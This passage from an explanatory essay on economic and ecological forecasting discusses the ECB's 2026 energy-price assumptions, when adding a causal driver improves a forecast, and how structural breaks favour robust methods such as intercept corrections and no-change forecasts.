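The trade result also calls for some caution. The financial crisis surprised every forecaster, so all their trade assumptions were wrong in 2009. The crisis also hurt the German economy in ways unrelated to trade, for example through the banks. The other institutions' errors would reflect this damage too, so the estimate would overstate the effect of trade. Because the study squares the errors, a year with large errors, like 2009, counts heavily.

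### How the 2026 forecasts followed the energy price

The war began shortly before the ECB's March 2026 forecast was due. In response, the ECB (2026) moved the cut-off to 11 March, two days before it completed the forecast, and averaged futures prices over three days instead of ten, so that the average included no pre-war prices. It also published an earlier version with a cut-off of 4 March.

| Forecast | Cut-off for energy prices | Oil price assumed for second quarter of 2026 | Inflation 2026 | Inflation 2027 | Inflation 2028 |
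|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 26 November | below $65 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| March 2026, early version | 4 March | $79 | 2.3% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| March 2026, final | 11 March | $90 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| June 2026 | 21 May | $112 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| September 2026 | 19 August | quarter already over | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

In March, one week of market news raised the inflation forecast for 2026 by 0.3 points. Each forecast up to June started from a higher oil price, but the staff always assumed, in line with futures prices, that oil would soon get cheaper. As a result, the forecast for 2026 rose by 1.1 points between December and June, while the forecast for 2028 did not change.

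Between March and June, the forecast of consumer energy inflation for 2026 rose by 2.2 points, which at a weight of 9% explains about 0.2 of the 0.4-point rise in the forecast of total inflation. Food and other prices account for the rest. In the September forecast, reported in Lane (2026), *Outlook for the euro area economy*, energy inflation for 2026 rose again, from 8.4% to 9.3%, but food inflation fell from 2.6% to 1.9%, and total inflation stayed at 3.0%. This was still the latest forecast on the ECB's *Macroeconomic projections* (2026) page in mid-November, with inflation expected to peak late in the year.

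### Whether leaving energy out would have been better

The ECB's accounts trace forecast errors to the energy prices that its staff assumed. This shows only that better assumptions would have helped, not how a forecast without energy prices would have done.

Take the miss of 2.0 points, with 1.6 due to the energy assumption, and imagine two ways it could have come about. The figures below are invented except for the errors of 1.6, 0.4 and 2.0:

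| Percentage points of inflation | Energy assumed to rise | Energy assumed to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of energy in the forecast | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Actual contribution of energy | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Error from the energy assumption | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Other errors | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total error | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total error if the forecast had left energy out | 3.4 | 1.5 |

The energy price assumption explains 80% of the error in both columns, but leaving energy out would have made one forecast much worse and the other better. As with Ashley's condition, including energy helps when the assumed path is closer to the actual one than the value the forecaster would otherwise have implied.

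The ECB's reviews of 2022, 2023 and 2026 do not settle the matter because they do not include a benchmark that uses only past inflation. They compare the staff's forecasts with those of other institutions, which made similar errors but also relied on energy assumptions. Chahad and colleagues also report that, over the whole period from 1999 to 2022, statistical tests found the inflation forecasts unbiased, meaning that they were not systematically too high or too low. An unbiased forecast can still be less accurate than a simpler one.

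The published figures for 2026 allow a rough comparison with a no-change forecast. In December 2025 the staff predicted 1.9% inflation for 2026, while a no-change forecast would have repeated the 2025 rate of 2.1%. If inflation in 2026 turns out to be the 3.0% that the ECB expected in September, the staff's forecast will have been 1.1 points too low and the no-change forecast 0.9 points too low. Neither forecast accounted for the war, and the energy assumption did not make the staff's forecast more accurate.

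The result was very different in March, when the staff predicted inflation of 3.1% for the second quarter. The latest monthly figure, for February, was 1.9%. Inflation was 3.0% in April and, on a first estimate, 3.2% in May. The no-change forecast was therefore more than a percentage point too low for both months, while the staff forecast was within 0.1 points of both figures.

The staff were partly lucky, because oil was about 25% more expensive that quarter than they had assumed. Something else must have offset this, perhaps government measures to hold down energy bills, which the March forecast had not included. Still, they knew in March that oil had already become much more expensive and that petrol prices would follow within weeks. A forecast based only on past inflation could not have reflected this, because the latest inflation figure dated from before the war.

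These two forecasts suggest that energy prices help most in predicting inflation just after a shock, before inflation has responded. But two forecasts cannot establish a general rule, and a good statistical model of past inflation might do better than assuming no change.

Apart from accuracy, a central bank has reason to include energy in its forecast because it needs to know why inflation is rising to set interest rates. If expensive oil is the cause and the price soon falls back, inflation may return to target without higher rates, but rapid wage growth could call for a different decision. A model based only on past inflation could predict 3% in both cases.

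### Scenarios beside the baseline

Because future energy prices are uncertain, the ECB publishes alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast, the baseline. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, the baseline followed market prices, while separate scenarios projected the effects of a large cut in Russian energy supplies.

In June 2026 the staff derived the alternative paths for energy prices from option prices. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price, so its price depends on how likely traders think large price moves are. Staff can use the prices of many options to estimate a probability distribution for oil and gas prices. The "severe" scenario follows the 95th percentile of that distribution, so option prices implied a 5% chance that energy prices would be higher.

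| June 2026 scenario | Percentile | Oil price, third quarter of 2026 | Inflation 2026 | Inflation 2027 | Inflation 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 25th | $88 | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Baseline | futures path | about $103 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Adverse | 75th | $122 | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Severe | 95th | $166 | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |

The adverse and severe scenarios assume higher energy prices, greater uncertainty, and stronger reactions to those prices from firms and workers. The last two assumptions explain much of the jump to 5.3%. When the ECB used its standard models and moved only oil and gas prices to the 95th percentile, inflation in 2027 rose by 2.1 points instead of 3.0.

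That simpler calculation comes close to the correction Feldstein proposed for forecast intervals, because it shows how much uncertainty the driver adds. Between the 25th and 75th percentiles of energy prices, inflation in 2027 ranges from 1.8% to 2.9%, even if the models are exactly right about everything else. (Option prices also reflect what traders will pay for protection, so the percentiles are not pure forecasts of probability.)

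The full scenarios are harder to judge afterwards. In March the adverse scenario had oil peaking at $119 in the second quarter, and by June the staff put that quarter's average at $112. Although oil came close to the scenario's figure, the June forecast for 2026 inflation was 3.0%, compared with 3.5% in the scenario. The scenario had also assumed a steep rise in gas prices, which had not happened.

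The staff assign no probabilities to the scenarios, and assume that neither governments nor the ECB would respond beyond what the baseline includes. If energy prices followed the severe path, the ECB would probably raise interest rates to keep inflation below 5.3%.

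## When the driver's effect is too small to estimate

The ECB's staff had to assume an oil price, but forecasters know some drivers in advance because a calendar or a budget fixes them. Including such a driver can still make a forecast worse, even if its effect never changes, because the forecaster has to estimate the size of that effect from past data.

### The cost of one more coefficient

Suppose the umbrella shop's town holds a street market in half of all months, on dates the council publishes years ahead. The shop sells 8 more umbrellas on average in a market month. The noise e, which covers everything else that moves sales, has a standard deviation of 40 umbrellas, so Var(e) is 1,600. The driver x is 1 in a market month and 0 in any other, so its variance is 0.25.

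Leaving the market out of the forecast adds b² × Var(x) to the MSE, or 64 × 0.25 = 16. The market does affect sales, but the variance it adds to sales is only 1% of the noise variance.

A forecaster who includes the market has to use an estimate of b. With n months of records, the error in that estimate has a variance of about Var(e)/(n × Var(x)). In the sales forecast, this error gets multiplied by the driver's distance from its average, so it adds

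Var(e)/(n × Var(x)) × Var(x) = Var(e)/n

to the MSE. The driver's variance cancels out, because a driver that moves a lot is easier to measure but also magnifies any mistake in the coefficient. Including the driver therefore pays only if Var(e)/n is smaller than b² × Var(x), which is the same as

n × b² × Var(x) / Var(e) > 1

| Months of records | MSE without the market | MSE with the market |
|---|---|---|
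| 25 | 1,616 | 1,664 |
| 50 | 1,616 | 1,632 |
| 100 | 1,616 | 1,616 |
| 200 | 1,616 | 1,608 |
| 400 | 1,616 | 1,604 |

The shop needs 100 months of data, more than eight years, before the forecast that uses markets is as accurate as the one that ignores them. Even then, the standard error of the estimated effect is 8 umbrellas, as large as the effect itself. With 25 months it is 16, and the shopkeeper has about a 31% chance of estimating that markets reduce sales. (Both forecasters also have to estimate the constant a, but this adds about the same error to each forecast, so the table ignores it.)

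The American presidential elections that Northcott discusses provide fewer than 20 usable observations, so a driver would have to contribute more than 5% of the noise variance to be worth including. Strong drivers easily exceed this threshold. The driver in the earlier worked example contributed 16, compared with a noise variance of 9, so a handful of observations would be enough.

The rule is hard to apply directly because b is unknown. Replacing b with its estimate makes the ratio too high by about one on average, so a driver with no effect typically seems to neither help nor hurt the forecast.

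A significance test is not a reliable way to decide whether to include the market in the forecast. With 100 months of data, the estimated effect has to be about 16 umbrellas, twice the true effect, to be significant at the 5% level. With 400 months, the market clearly belongs in the forecast, but its estimated effect would still fail the test about half the time.

### Many causes, and causes that move together

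With 100 observations, estimating one unnecessary coefficient raises the MSE by only about 1% and the RMSE by about 0.5%. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, likewise finds that keeping a model small has only a slight effect on accuracy as long as the true coefficients stay constant.

The added error grows with the number of coefficients. Suppose umbrella sales have ten causes like the market, unrelated to one another, each adding 16 to the MSE when left out. Leaving them all out gives an MSE of 1,760, and knowing all ten effects exactly would reduce it to 1,600. But estimating them from 50 months of records adds 10 × 32 = 320, for an MSE of 1,920, so including the ten true causes makes the forecast worse than omitting them. The break-even point is still about 100 months, though this approximation is less accurate with more coefficients. If the drivers are normally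 distributed, the exact figure is 103 months for one such cause and 112 for ten.

Adding a driver with no effect lowers the average squared error in the data used for fitting by about Var(e)/n and raises it by about as much in new data, so a better fit to past data doesn't show that a model will predict better. Shmueli lists papers from several fields in which researchers nevertheless mistake a good fit for predictive power. In one, they calculated R², the share of past variation a model accounts for, to study how well forest beetles could be predicted.

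Causes that move together are even less worth separating. Say the shop already includes the market and considers adding the number of coach parties booked into town, which contributes another 16 but has a correlation of 0.9 with market months. If the shopkeeper leaves the coaches out, the market's coefficient absorbs most of their effect. The loss is only the part that the market cannot stand in for:

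b² × Var(x) × (1 − 0.9²) = 16 × 0.19 = 3.04

The extra coefficient still costs 1,600/n, so the shop would need about 526 months, nearly 44 years, to gain from adding the coaches.

Statisticians usually warn that correlated drivers make each coefficient unreliable. This matters a great deal for explaining sales, but in a forecast the errors largely offset each other as long as the drivers keep moving together. With 100 months of records and both drivers in the equation, estimation error adds about 17 to the expected squared error in a market month with one standard deviation more coaches than usual. It adds 320 if the same number of coaches arrives in a month without a market. Hendry likewise finds that correlation among drivers does little harm in a constant world and more if the correlation changes.

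Shmueli gives the general rule, which comes from work by Wu, Harris and McAuley. Suppose a smaller model omits q of the true model's drivers. It predicts better when

q × Var(e) > S

S measures the loss from omitting drivers. To calculate it, we find the part of the omitted drivers' contribution to each past observation that the remaining drivers cannot reproduce, square it, and add up the squares. If only one driver is omitted and it is unrelated to the rest, S is n × b² × Var(x), which gives the break-even rule again.

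The smaller model therefore tends to forecast better when the data are noisy or the sample is small. It also tends to do so when the omitted drivers have small effects, hardly varied in the sample, or closely follow the drivers that remain. An advertising budget that has stayed the same for ten years may have a large effect on sales, but the records from those years contain almost no information about that effect. Omitting the budget does little harm to the forecasts until the firm changes it.

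### The correct equation with the wrong numbers

These calculations assume that the estimates are right on average, which may not be true even when the forecaster has the correct equations. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) simulated animal populations from known equations, added noise, and fitted the same equations to the noisy data. The fitted parameters were often far from the true ones, and the forecasts were inaccurate.

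State-space reconstruction, which needs no equation for the population, gave the best short-term forecasts. It finds earlier stretches of the series that resemble the most recent one and forecasts from what followed them. Its forecasts were the best even when it used the record of only one species from a system of several interacting variables.

The simplest of the four models in the experiment is the logistic map:

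next population = r × N × (1 − N/K)

N is the current population, r its growth rate and K a limit on its size. When r is 3.7, the population is chaotic, meaning tiny differences in its starting size soon become large. If one population starts at 40% of K and another at 41%, after ten steps the first is at 53% and the second at 83%.

In the simulations, random disturbances of about 0.5% affected the population at each step, and the observed counts were typically wrong by about 20%. Each series had 100 steps, 50 for fitting and 50 for testing.

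Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, traced the poor forecasts to the way Perretti and colleagues had fitted the equation. Because the population dynamics are chaotic, even a simulation with the true growth rate, r, soon diverges from the observed series. A lower growth rate, which makes the simulated population settle near its average, fits a long series better. The standard fitting method therefore estimated r too low and treated real swings in the population as counting errors.

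To remove the bias, Hartig and Dormann cut the 50 observations into ten pieces of five steps and gave each piece its own starting point, so that the simulations had no time to drift away from the data. This nearly removed the bias in 50 simulated data sets. The short-term forecasts were only slightly worse than those made with the true parameters, and better than the model-free forecasts whose errors Perretti and colleagues had published. Hartig and Dormann did not rerun the model-free methods, and they tested only the logistic map, though they expect the other models to behave similarly. Both teams also started each mechanistic forecast from the true population size, which a forecaster whose counts have 20% errors would not know.

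At long range, the true parameters produced worse forecasts than the wrong ones. Once a simulated population has drifted away from the real one, the two are unrelated series with the same variance, so their difference has twice the variance of either one. The RMSE is then about 1.41 (√2) times the population's standard deviation, whereas always forecasting the average gives an RMSE of 1 standard deviation. A forecaster could avoid this extra error by running the true model many times with different random disturbances and averaging the runs, because the averaged forecast would settle at the population's average.

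Perretti and colleagues replied that a real population never follows the modelled equation exactly, and they called the belief that it does "the true model myth". This is a fair point about nature, but it gives up the claim in their title, which was about the correct model. Hartig and Dormann have the better argument on that claim, at least for the logistic map. However, Hartig and Dormann could see that the standard estimates were wrong because they had chosen the true growth rate themselves. They acknowledge that the bias might have gone unnoticed with field data.

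A later defence of mechanistic models, *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, proposes simulating data from the fitted model and checking whether they look like the observations. A model that wrongly predicts a nearly steady population should fail this check. The paper argues that model-free forecasts are riskier because nobody can tell in advance how reliable they are.

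Evidence from real populations is mixed. The review *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* cites work on some wild animal populations in which the most accurate forecast repeated the latest observation. But in *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*, three mechanistic models of how the disease spreads were consistently more accurate than a statistical model of past cases when forecasting one to six months ahead.

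Sometimes a driver fails to improve a forecast because the equation gives its effect the wrong form. Ocean conditions affect sockeye salmon from the Fraser River in Canada, yet adding them to the standard equation for salmon numbers had not significantly improved the forecasts. In *Equation-free Mechanistic Ecosystem Forecasting using Empirical Dynamic Modeling*, Ye, Beamish and colleagues (2015) used state-space reconstruction, which does not assume the form of the relation in advance, and found that environmental factors significantly improved the forecasts.

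### Statistically significant causes of civil war

Political scientists have found many variables that are statistically significantly related to the outbreak of civil war. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared the significance of such variables with their predictive power and concluded that the significant results had given little accurate guidance about where wars would start. They argue that the field is unlikely to get much beyond broad statements about GDP per capita and population being the major causes until researchers routinely test predictions on data not used for fitting.

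An invented example shows how a statistically significant cause can be almost useless for forecasting. In a dataset of 6,000 country-years, each covering one country for one year, half have a risk factor that raises the chance of a new war from 1% to 2% a year, so a new war remains very unlikely everywhere. The records would contain about 30 outbreaks without the factor and 60 with it, a difference of more than three standard errors, which few researchers would doubt. But a forecaster who applies the base rate of 1.5% to every country has an MSE of 0.01478, and using the risk factor lowers it only to 0.01475, an improvement of about 0.2%.

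In this example the risk factor belongs in the model, since the break-even ratio is about 10, but it adds very little. Real studies can do worse, because successive years in one country are not independent, so 6,000 country-years contain less information than 6,000 independent observations would. Researchers may also try many variables and publish the ones that pass the test, which favours variables whose effects the sample happens to exaggerate.

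Models built for forecasting can avoid some of this loss. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (Ward 2013) describes a model that forecasts conflict month by month, up to six months ahead, and takes into account each country's social and geographical surroundings. Its forecasts were about as accurate as its fit to the previous ten years, so it had not merely fitted the noise in the past data. But this does not show how much the drivers contributed, because conflicts often continue from one month to the next and a no-change forecast could also score well.

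### Shrinking, pooling and combining

A forecaster does not have to choose between a driver's full estimated effect and none of it. Shrinkage multiplies the estimated coefficient by a weight w between 0 and 1. The driver then adds

(1 − w)² × b² × Var(x) + w² × Var(e)/n

to the MSE. The trade-off is the same as with a noisy driver forecast, except that the noise now comes from estimating the coefficient. If R is the break-even ratio n × b² × Var(x)/Var(e), the best weight is R/(1 + R), which is one half at the break-even point. For the ten causes of umbrella sales:

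| Months of records | MSE, all ten left out | MSE, full estimated effects | Best weight | MSE at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,760 | 1,920 | 0.33 | 1,707 |
| 100 | 1,760 | 1,760 | 0.50 | 1,680 |
| 400 | 1,760 | 1,640 | 0.80 | 1,632 |

At the best weight, the ten causes improve the forecast even with 50 months of data, but having to estimate the weight reduces the gain, as in Ashley's simulations. A shrunken coefficient is also deliberately too small, so the shopkeeper shouldn't use it to decide whether an extra market is worth paying for.

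Prior knowledge can guide the shrinking. In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes which coefficient values are plausible before anyone looks at the data, and it pulls the estimates towards those values. Gelman (2012), in *The last word on the Canadian lynx series*, reports an example by Cavan Reilly and Angelique Zeringue, who fitted a simple predator–prey model with a weak prior to 80 years of lynx numbers and forecast the next 34. The model's forecasts had an RMSE of 1,480, against 1,600 for a standard statistical model with more than twice as many parameters. Here, causal theory simplified the forecasting problem by leaving fewer coefficients to estimate. But this is only one series, and the difference is modest.

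Pooling estimates one coefficient from several related series. Suppose twenty shops in different towns each have 25 months of records. Estimating the market's effect separately adds 64 to each shop's MSE, but a common estimate from all 500 observations adds only 3.2. The shops may differ, however. If the true effect varies between them with a standard deviation of 4 umbrellas, using the common estimate adds another 16 × 0.25 = 4, for a total of 7.2, which is still far below 64. With 400 months of records per shop, separate estimates would add only 4 each, and pooling would no longer help. Pooling also helps less if the same disturbances, such as a recession, affect every shop, because the twenty shops then do not provide twenty independent measurements.

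Combining forecasts is the simplest remedy. Averaging a forecast that includes the market with one that leaves it out halves the market's estimated effect. For this driver, the average beats both forecasts when there are between about 34 and 299 months of records. Outside that range it is only slightly worse than the better of the two. With 25 months, for example, its MSE is 1,620, compared with 1,616 without the market and 1,664 with it. But an equal average adds a lot of error when the driver is strong and well measured. In the earlier worked example, halving a correctly known effect would raise the MSE from 9 to 13.

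## When the relation between driver and target changes

With enough records, the umbrella shop could measure how the street market affects its sales, but only if that effect stayed the same. Old records are misleading after a structural break, a lasting change in the average of a series or in the relation between driver and target. For example, a competitor might open next door, or a new bridge might double the number of visitors to the market.

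### Why a shift in the average does the most damage

The rule from the beginning was "100 umbrellas a month, plus 20 for every rainy day". If months have ten rainy days on average, with a standard deviation of three, average sales are 300. If a competitor then takes away 60 sales a month, the constant in the rule should fall from 100 to 40, and forecasts from the old rule are 60 too high on average. A shopkeeper who keeps ordering by the old rule has about 360 unsold umbrellas after six months.

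Suppose instead that each rainy day now adds 30 umbrella sales rather than 20, while average sales stay at 300 because fewer people buy in dry weather. The old rule's forecasts are too low in wet months and too high in dry ones, but right on average. These errors add 10² × 9 = 900 to the MSE, compared with 60² = 3,600 for the competitor. The stock left over from a dry month also sells in the next wet one.

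Economists call a change in the average a location shift. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) argue in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that such shifts are the main reason forecasts suddenly become much worse than their past record suggested. A change in a driver's effect harms forecasts in a similar way if it also moves the target's average. If each rainy day added 30 umbrella sales and the constant stayed at 100, average sales would rise to 400, and the old rule's forecasts would be 100 too low on average.

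The errors persist because most forecasting models pull the forecast back towards the average in the data used to fit them. *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017) gives two examples from the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. COMPASS, a theory-based model that the Bank of England developed later and then ran on those years, predicted increases while output was falling sharply. So did a simple autoregressive model, which forecasts American GDP from its own past. The American model contained no drivers, so leaving out the causes does not in itself protect a forecast from a break.

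### The argument of Clements and Hendry

The traditional theory of economic forecasting assumes that the model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure will hardly change over the forecast period. If so, forecasters should use the model that fits the past best. In the 1990s the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry started from the weaker premises that models are simplified and wrong in many ways, and that economies evolve and occasionally shift abruptly.

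Hendry shows that neither premise alone makes causes unhelpful. If a model is exactly right and its equation changes whenever the economy does, no further variable can improve its forecasts, and replacing a cause with something that merely correlates with it makes them worse. But to keep such a model right, a forecaster would have to know about every break as it happened.

Suppose next that the model is wrong but the process that generates the data is stable. The model may omit several drivers, but these vary around fixed averages, so its constant term captures their average effect. Its forecasts are right on average and about as accurate as its fit to past data. Adding a missing cause generally improves them if there are enough data to estimate its effect. A variable that is not a cause can also help, by serving as a proxy for a missing cause.

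The guarantee no longer holds when the model is wrong and the process being forecast also changes. In Hendry's counterexample, an invented economy's output depends on the previous period's exchange rate until the regime changes, for example when the country leaves a currency system. After that, output depends on a different variable, R. A forecaster who does not know about the change fits a single regression, with both drivers, to all the data.

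If the switch comes after 80 of 100 periods, Hendry's formula implies that the regression gives the exchange rate about 64% of its old effect and R about 36% of its new one. If the old relation would put output at 100 and the new one puts it at 60, the forecast is about 85.5, which is 25.5 too high on average. The no-change forecast has no average error, because R is as likely to rise as to fall. The regression forecasts worse even though it includes the right cause, because it also includes one that no longer matters.

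This proves that a causal model can do worse than the no-change forecast, which is enough for Clements and Hendry to reject the traditional guarantee, but it doesn't prove that causal models usually do worse. A forecaster who knew the date of the switch could drop the exchange rate and do better than the no-change forecast. In practice, whether the causal model does better depends on how often large breaks occur and how long forecasters take to notice them.

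There is strong evidence that breaks occur over long periods. British births fell by about a third between 1964 and 1977, after the contraceptive pill became available. Most of the sudden shifts that Hendry finds in Britain's post-war GDP growth coincided with major changes in economic policy. But these examples span decades, and a firm that forecasts a few months ahead may go years without a break. In *On winning forecasting competitions in economics*, Clements claims only that non-causal models do better at short horizons when the test period includes the time just after a break.

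### Why knowing the driver may not help

Knowing a driver's future values may not protect a forecaster when the equation linking the driver to the target changes. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, examine models with outside drivers, which are variables such as commodity prices that the forecaster takes from elsewhere instead of modelling. They start with the most favourable case, in which the forecaster has the correct equation, the exact coefficients and the driver's future values, and then consider a change in the equation.

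One of the equations in their simulations is

y(t) = 0.5·y(t−1) + z(t) + e(t)

Half of the last value of the target, y, carries over to the next period. The driver z averages 5, and the noise e averages zero. The long-run average of y is 10, because 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10. If the carry-over rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the long-run average rises to 20, because 0.75 × 20 + 5 = 20, even though neither z nor its effect has changed.

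When the change comes, y averages 10, so its next value averages 0.75 × 10 + 5 = 12.5. A forecaster who knows z but still uses the old carry-over predicts 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10 on average, which is 2.5 too low. A second forecaster doesn't know about z but has learned from past data that y averages 10 and, assuming z has no persistence of its own, tends to move halfway back to 10 each period. This forecaster also predicts 10 on average and makes the same average error.

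One period later, y averages 0.75 × 12.5 + 5 = 14.375. The unrevised model with z predicts 11.25, which is 3.125 too low. The no-change forecast of 12.5 is only 1.875 too low.

| Periods after the change | Average of y | Average error of unrevised model, with or without z | Average error of no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 14.375 | 3.125 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 15.78 | 3.59 | 1.41 |
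| 5 | 17.63 | 4.21 | 0.79 |
| Long run | 20 | 5 | 0 |

The model's error grows because the model keeps forecasting a move back towards 10 while y is moving towards 20. The no-change forecast always lags behind y, but by less each period.

If z had averaged zero, y would have averaged zero both before and after the change, and the higher carry-over would have caused no average error. In Hendry and Mizon's simulations, forecasts stayed within their prediction intervals after the break when the averages were zero, but clearly failed when z averaged 5, and including z made little difference. The result does not depend on how one measures z. Measuring it as a distance from 5 only moves the 5 into the equation's constant, and the average of y still shifts from 10 to 20.

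### What the average error leaves out

These results are about the average error, but leaving z out also generally raises the variance of the errors. Suppose z and e each have a variance of 1. Before the break, knowing z halves the MSE, from 2 to 1. In the first period after the break, both forecasts have an average error of 2.5, which adds 6.25 to each MSE. The MSE is then 7.42 with z and 8.42 without it. Knowing z still lowers the MSE by 1, but that is only a 12% reduction.

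A driver that varies a lot can be worth keeping even in an outdated model. If z had a variance of 9, the unrevised model with z would have an MSE of 11.9 in the second period after the break, compared with 14.6 for the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast would have a smaller average error but would miss the movements in z. But as y approached its new average, the model's average error would grow and eventually outweigh the benefit of including z.

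### When the driver's own average shifts

Knowing the driver does help the forecast when the break is in the driver itself. Suppose the carry-over stays at 0.5 but the average of z rises from 5 to 8. The next value of y then averages 13. A forecaster who knows z is right on average, because the equation is still correct, while one who leaves z out predicts 10, which is 3 too low on average.

Most forecasters have to predict z. If they predict 7, their forecast of y is 1 too low. If they miss the shift and still predict 5, it is 3 too low, the same error as if they had left z out. If they overreact and predict 12, it is 4 too high. Hendry and Mizon's condition is that forecasting the driver reduces the average error only if the forecast is closer to the driver's new average than the old average is. In this example, the forecast of z must be between 5 and 11.

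The condition concerns only the part of the error that comes from z, and other breaks can also change the total error. If the carry-over also rose to 0.75, a forecast of y that left z out would be 5.5 too low, while one that predicted 12 for z would be only 1.5 too high. The overreaction would add 4 to the second forecast, but the outdated carry-over would happen to lower it by 2.5.

### Forecasts that adapt after a break

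Forecasters can use methods that economists call robust devices to make a model adapt more quickly once a break has appeared in the data, but these methods do not help to foresee the break. Hendry compares a model that includes long-run relations between variables with one that drops them and uses only changes in the variables. Both have the same average error in forecasts made before a break.

An intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the worked example, the forecast from the model with z was 2.5 too low on average in the first period after the break. Adding 2.5 to the next forecast raises it from 11.25 to 13.75 and reduces its average error from 3.125 to 0.625.

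Differencing means forecasting the change in the target instead of its level. The simplest version predicts a change of zero, which gives the no-change forecast. A fuller version takes the fitted equation and turns every term into a change:

forecast of y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.5 × [y(t) − y(t−1)] + [z(t+1) − z(t)]

The forecast no longer uses the old average of 10, but it still uses z. For this equation, the result is the same as with the intercept correction.

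The following table gives the MSE when z and e each have a variance of 1 and the forecaster knows z in advance:

| Forecast | Before the break | First period after | Second period after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with z | 1.00 | 7.42 | 10.98 |
| Model without z | 2.00 | 8.42 | 11.98 |
| No-change forecast | 2.67 | 8.42 | 5.73 |
| Model with z and intercept correction | 2.00 | 7.92 | 2.03 |

In calm periods, the intercept correction doubles the MSE of the model with z, because the latest error is then pure noise and the correction adds it to the next forecast. Castle, Clements and Hendry compare robust devices to insurance, which costs something in good times and pays out in bad ones. Here, the correction's gain in the second period after the break would offset its losses over about nine calm periods, while the no-change forecast's gain in that period would offset its losses over only about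 three.

An intercept correction can also make the forecast worse after a one-off event. If a burst pipe closes the umbrella shop for a week and it sells 60 fewer umbrellas than forecast, the correction lowers the next month's forecast by 60, although the shop has reopened. A mistake in the latest sales figure distorts the next forecast in the same way. The shopkeeper could add only half of the latest error, which in the worked case would raise the MSE in calm periods from 1 to 1.25 instead of 2. But the forecast would then adapt more slowly after a real break.

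The choice of method also matters for forecasts several periods ahead. The usual approach applies a one-period equation repeatedly, so each step pulls the forecast further towards the old average. A direct forecast uses an equation fitted to the horizon, such as one that relates sales to their level six months earlier. Chevillon (2016), in *Multistep Forecasting in the Presence of Location Shifts*, finds that direct forecasts are relatively robust to breaks and that their advantage grows with the horizon. Data for the G7 economies support this.

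### Forecasts through the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic caused breaks large enough to test these ideas. In *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021), Castle, Doornik and Hendry fitted an equation for British unemployment to monthly data from 2002 to 2019. One of its drivers was a rough measure of how profitable it is to hire, calculated as the economy's real growth rate minus the real interest rate. The equation passed its statistical tests and explained unemployment through the 2008 financial crisis without adjustment for a break.

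In April 2020, output was 28% lower than a year earlier. With the estimated coefficient of 0.028, that fall adds about 0.8 percentage points to that month's unemployment forecast, about nine times the equation's usual error. The equation therefore predicted a steep rise in the spring, but unemployment stayed low. Under the government's furlough scheme, the state paid 80% of the wages of workers whom firms could not otherwise have kept. The correlation between the hiring measure and the yearly change in unemployment was −0.61 before 2020 and 0.03 over the first nine months of 2020.

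Better forecasts of output would not have prevented this failure, because the researchers gave the equation actual output figures. Output had collapsed, so the equation predicted a jump in unemployment that the policy prevented. The researchers also tried Cardt, a method that averages three simple extrapolations of a series and limits how far it extends trends. Cardt used no economic drivers, and its forecasts adapted quickly to the effects of the policy.

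Castle and colleagues use the gap between the two sets of forecasts to measure how many jobs the policy saved. This is reasonable as a scenario, but it assumes that the old relation would have held during a fall in output far larger than any in the data used to fit that relation.

The same team had used their extrapolative methods since March 2020 to forecast Covid-19 cases and deaths. In *Short-term forecasting of the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Doornik, Castle and Hendry reported better forecasts than some epidemiological models early in the pandemic. The 2021 paper compares Cardt's forecasts of total British cases and deaths with those of two American institutions:

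| Forecasts seven days ahead | Number of forecasts | Average error of the other model | Average error of Cardt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Los Alamos National Laboratory | 51 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Deaths, Los Alamos National Laboratory | 51 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths, Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation | 18 | 6.8% | 4.1% |

This is only modest evidence against causal models. Both rival models were partly statistical, and the larger gap is based on 18 forecasts. The percentages are small partly because the forecasts were of running totals, most of which had already accumulated. Forecasting only one week ahead also favours extrapolation, since most people who will die of an infection within a week already have it. The comparison provides little evidence about forecasts several months ahead, when the spread of the disease matters more.

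Extrapolation had a clearer advantage when officials changed how they counted deaths. In August 2020, Britain began to count a death as Covid-related only if the person had tested positive within the previous 28 days, and revised the earlier figures to match. Forecasters who use a model of how the disease spreads have to adjust it by hand for such a change, whereas an extrapolation adapts as soon as the new figures arrive.

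Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted a simple autoregressive model to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020 and used it to forecast each month from January 2021 to June 2022. The model fitted the lockdown period very poorly but forecast well. When they added seven indicators to account for the breaks, three for single months and four for longer shifts, the model fitted the past closely but forecast very badly.

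The simple model did well partly by accident. When a regression ignores a shift in the average, the shift is treated as persistence, which pushes the estimated carry-over towards 1. With a carry-over of 1 and no trend, the model's forecast is the no-change forecast, so the model became robust to the breaks even though it described them badly.

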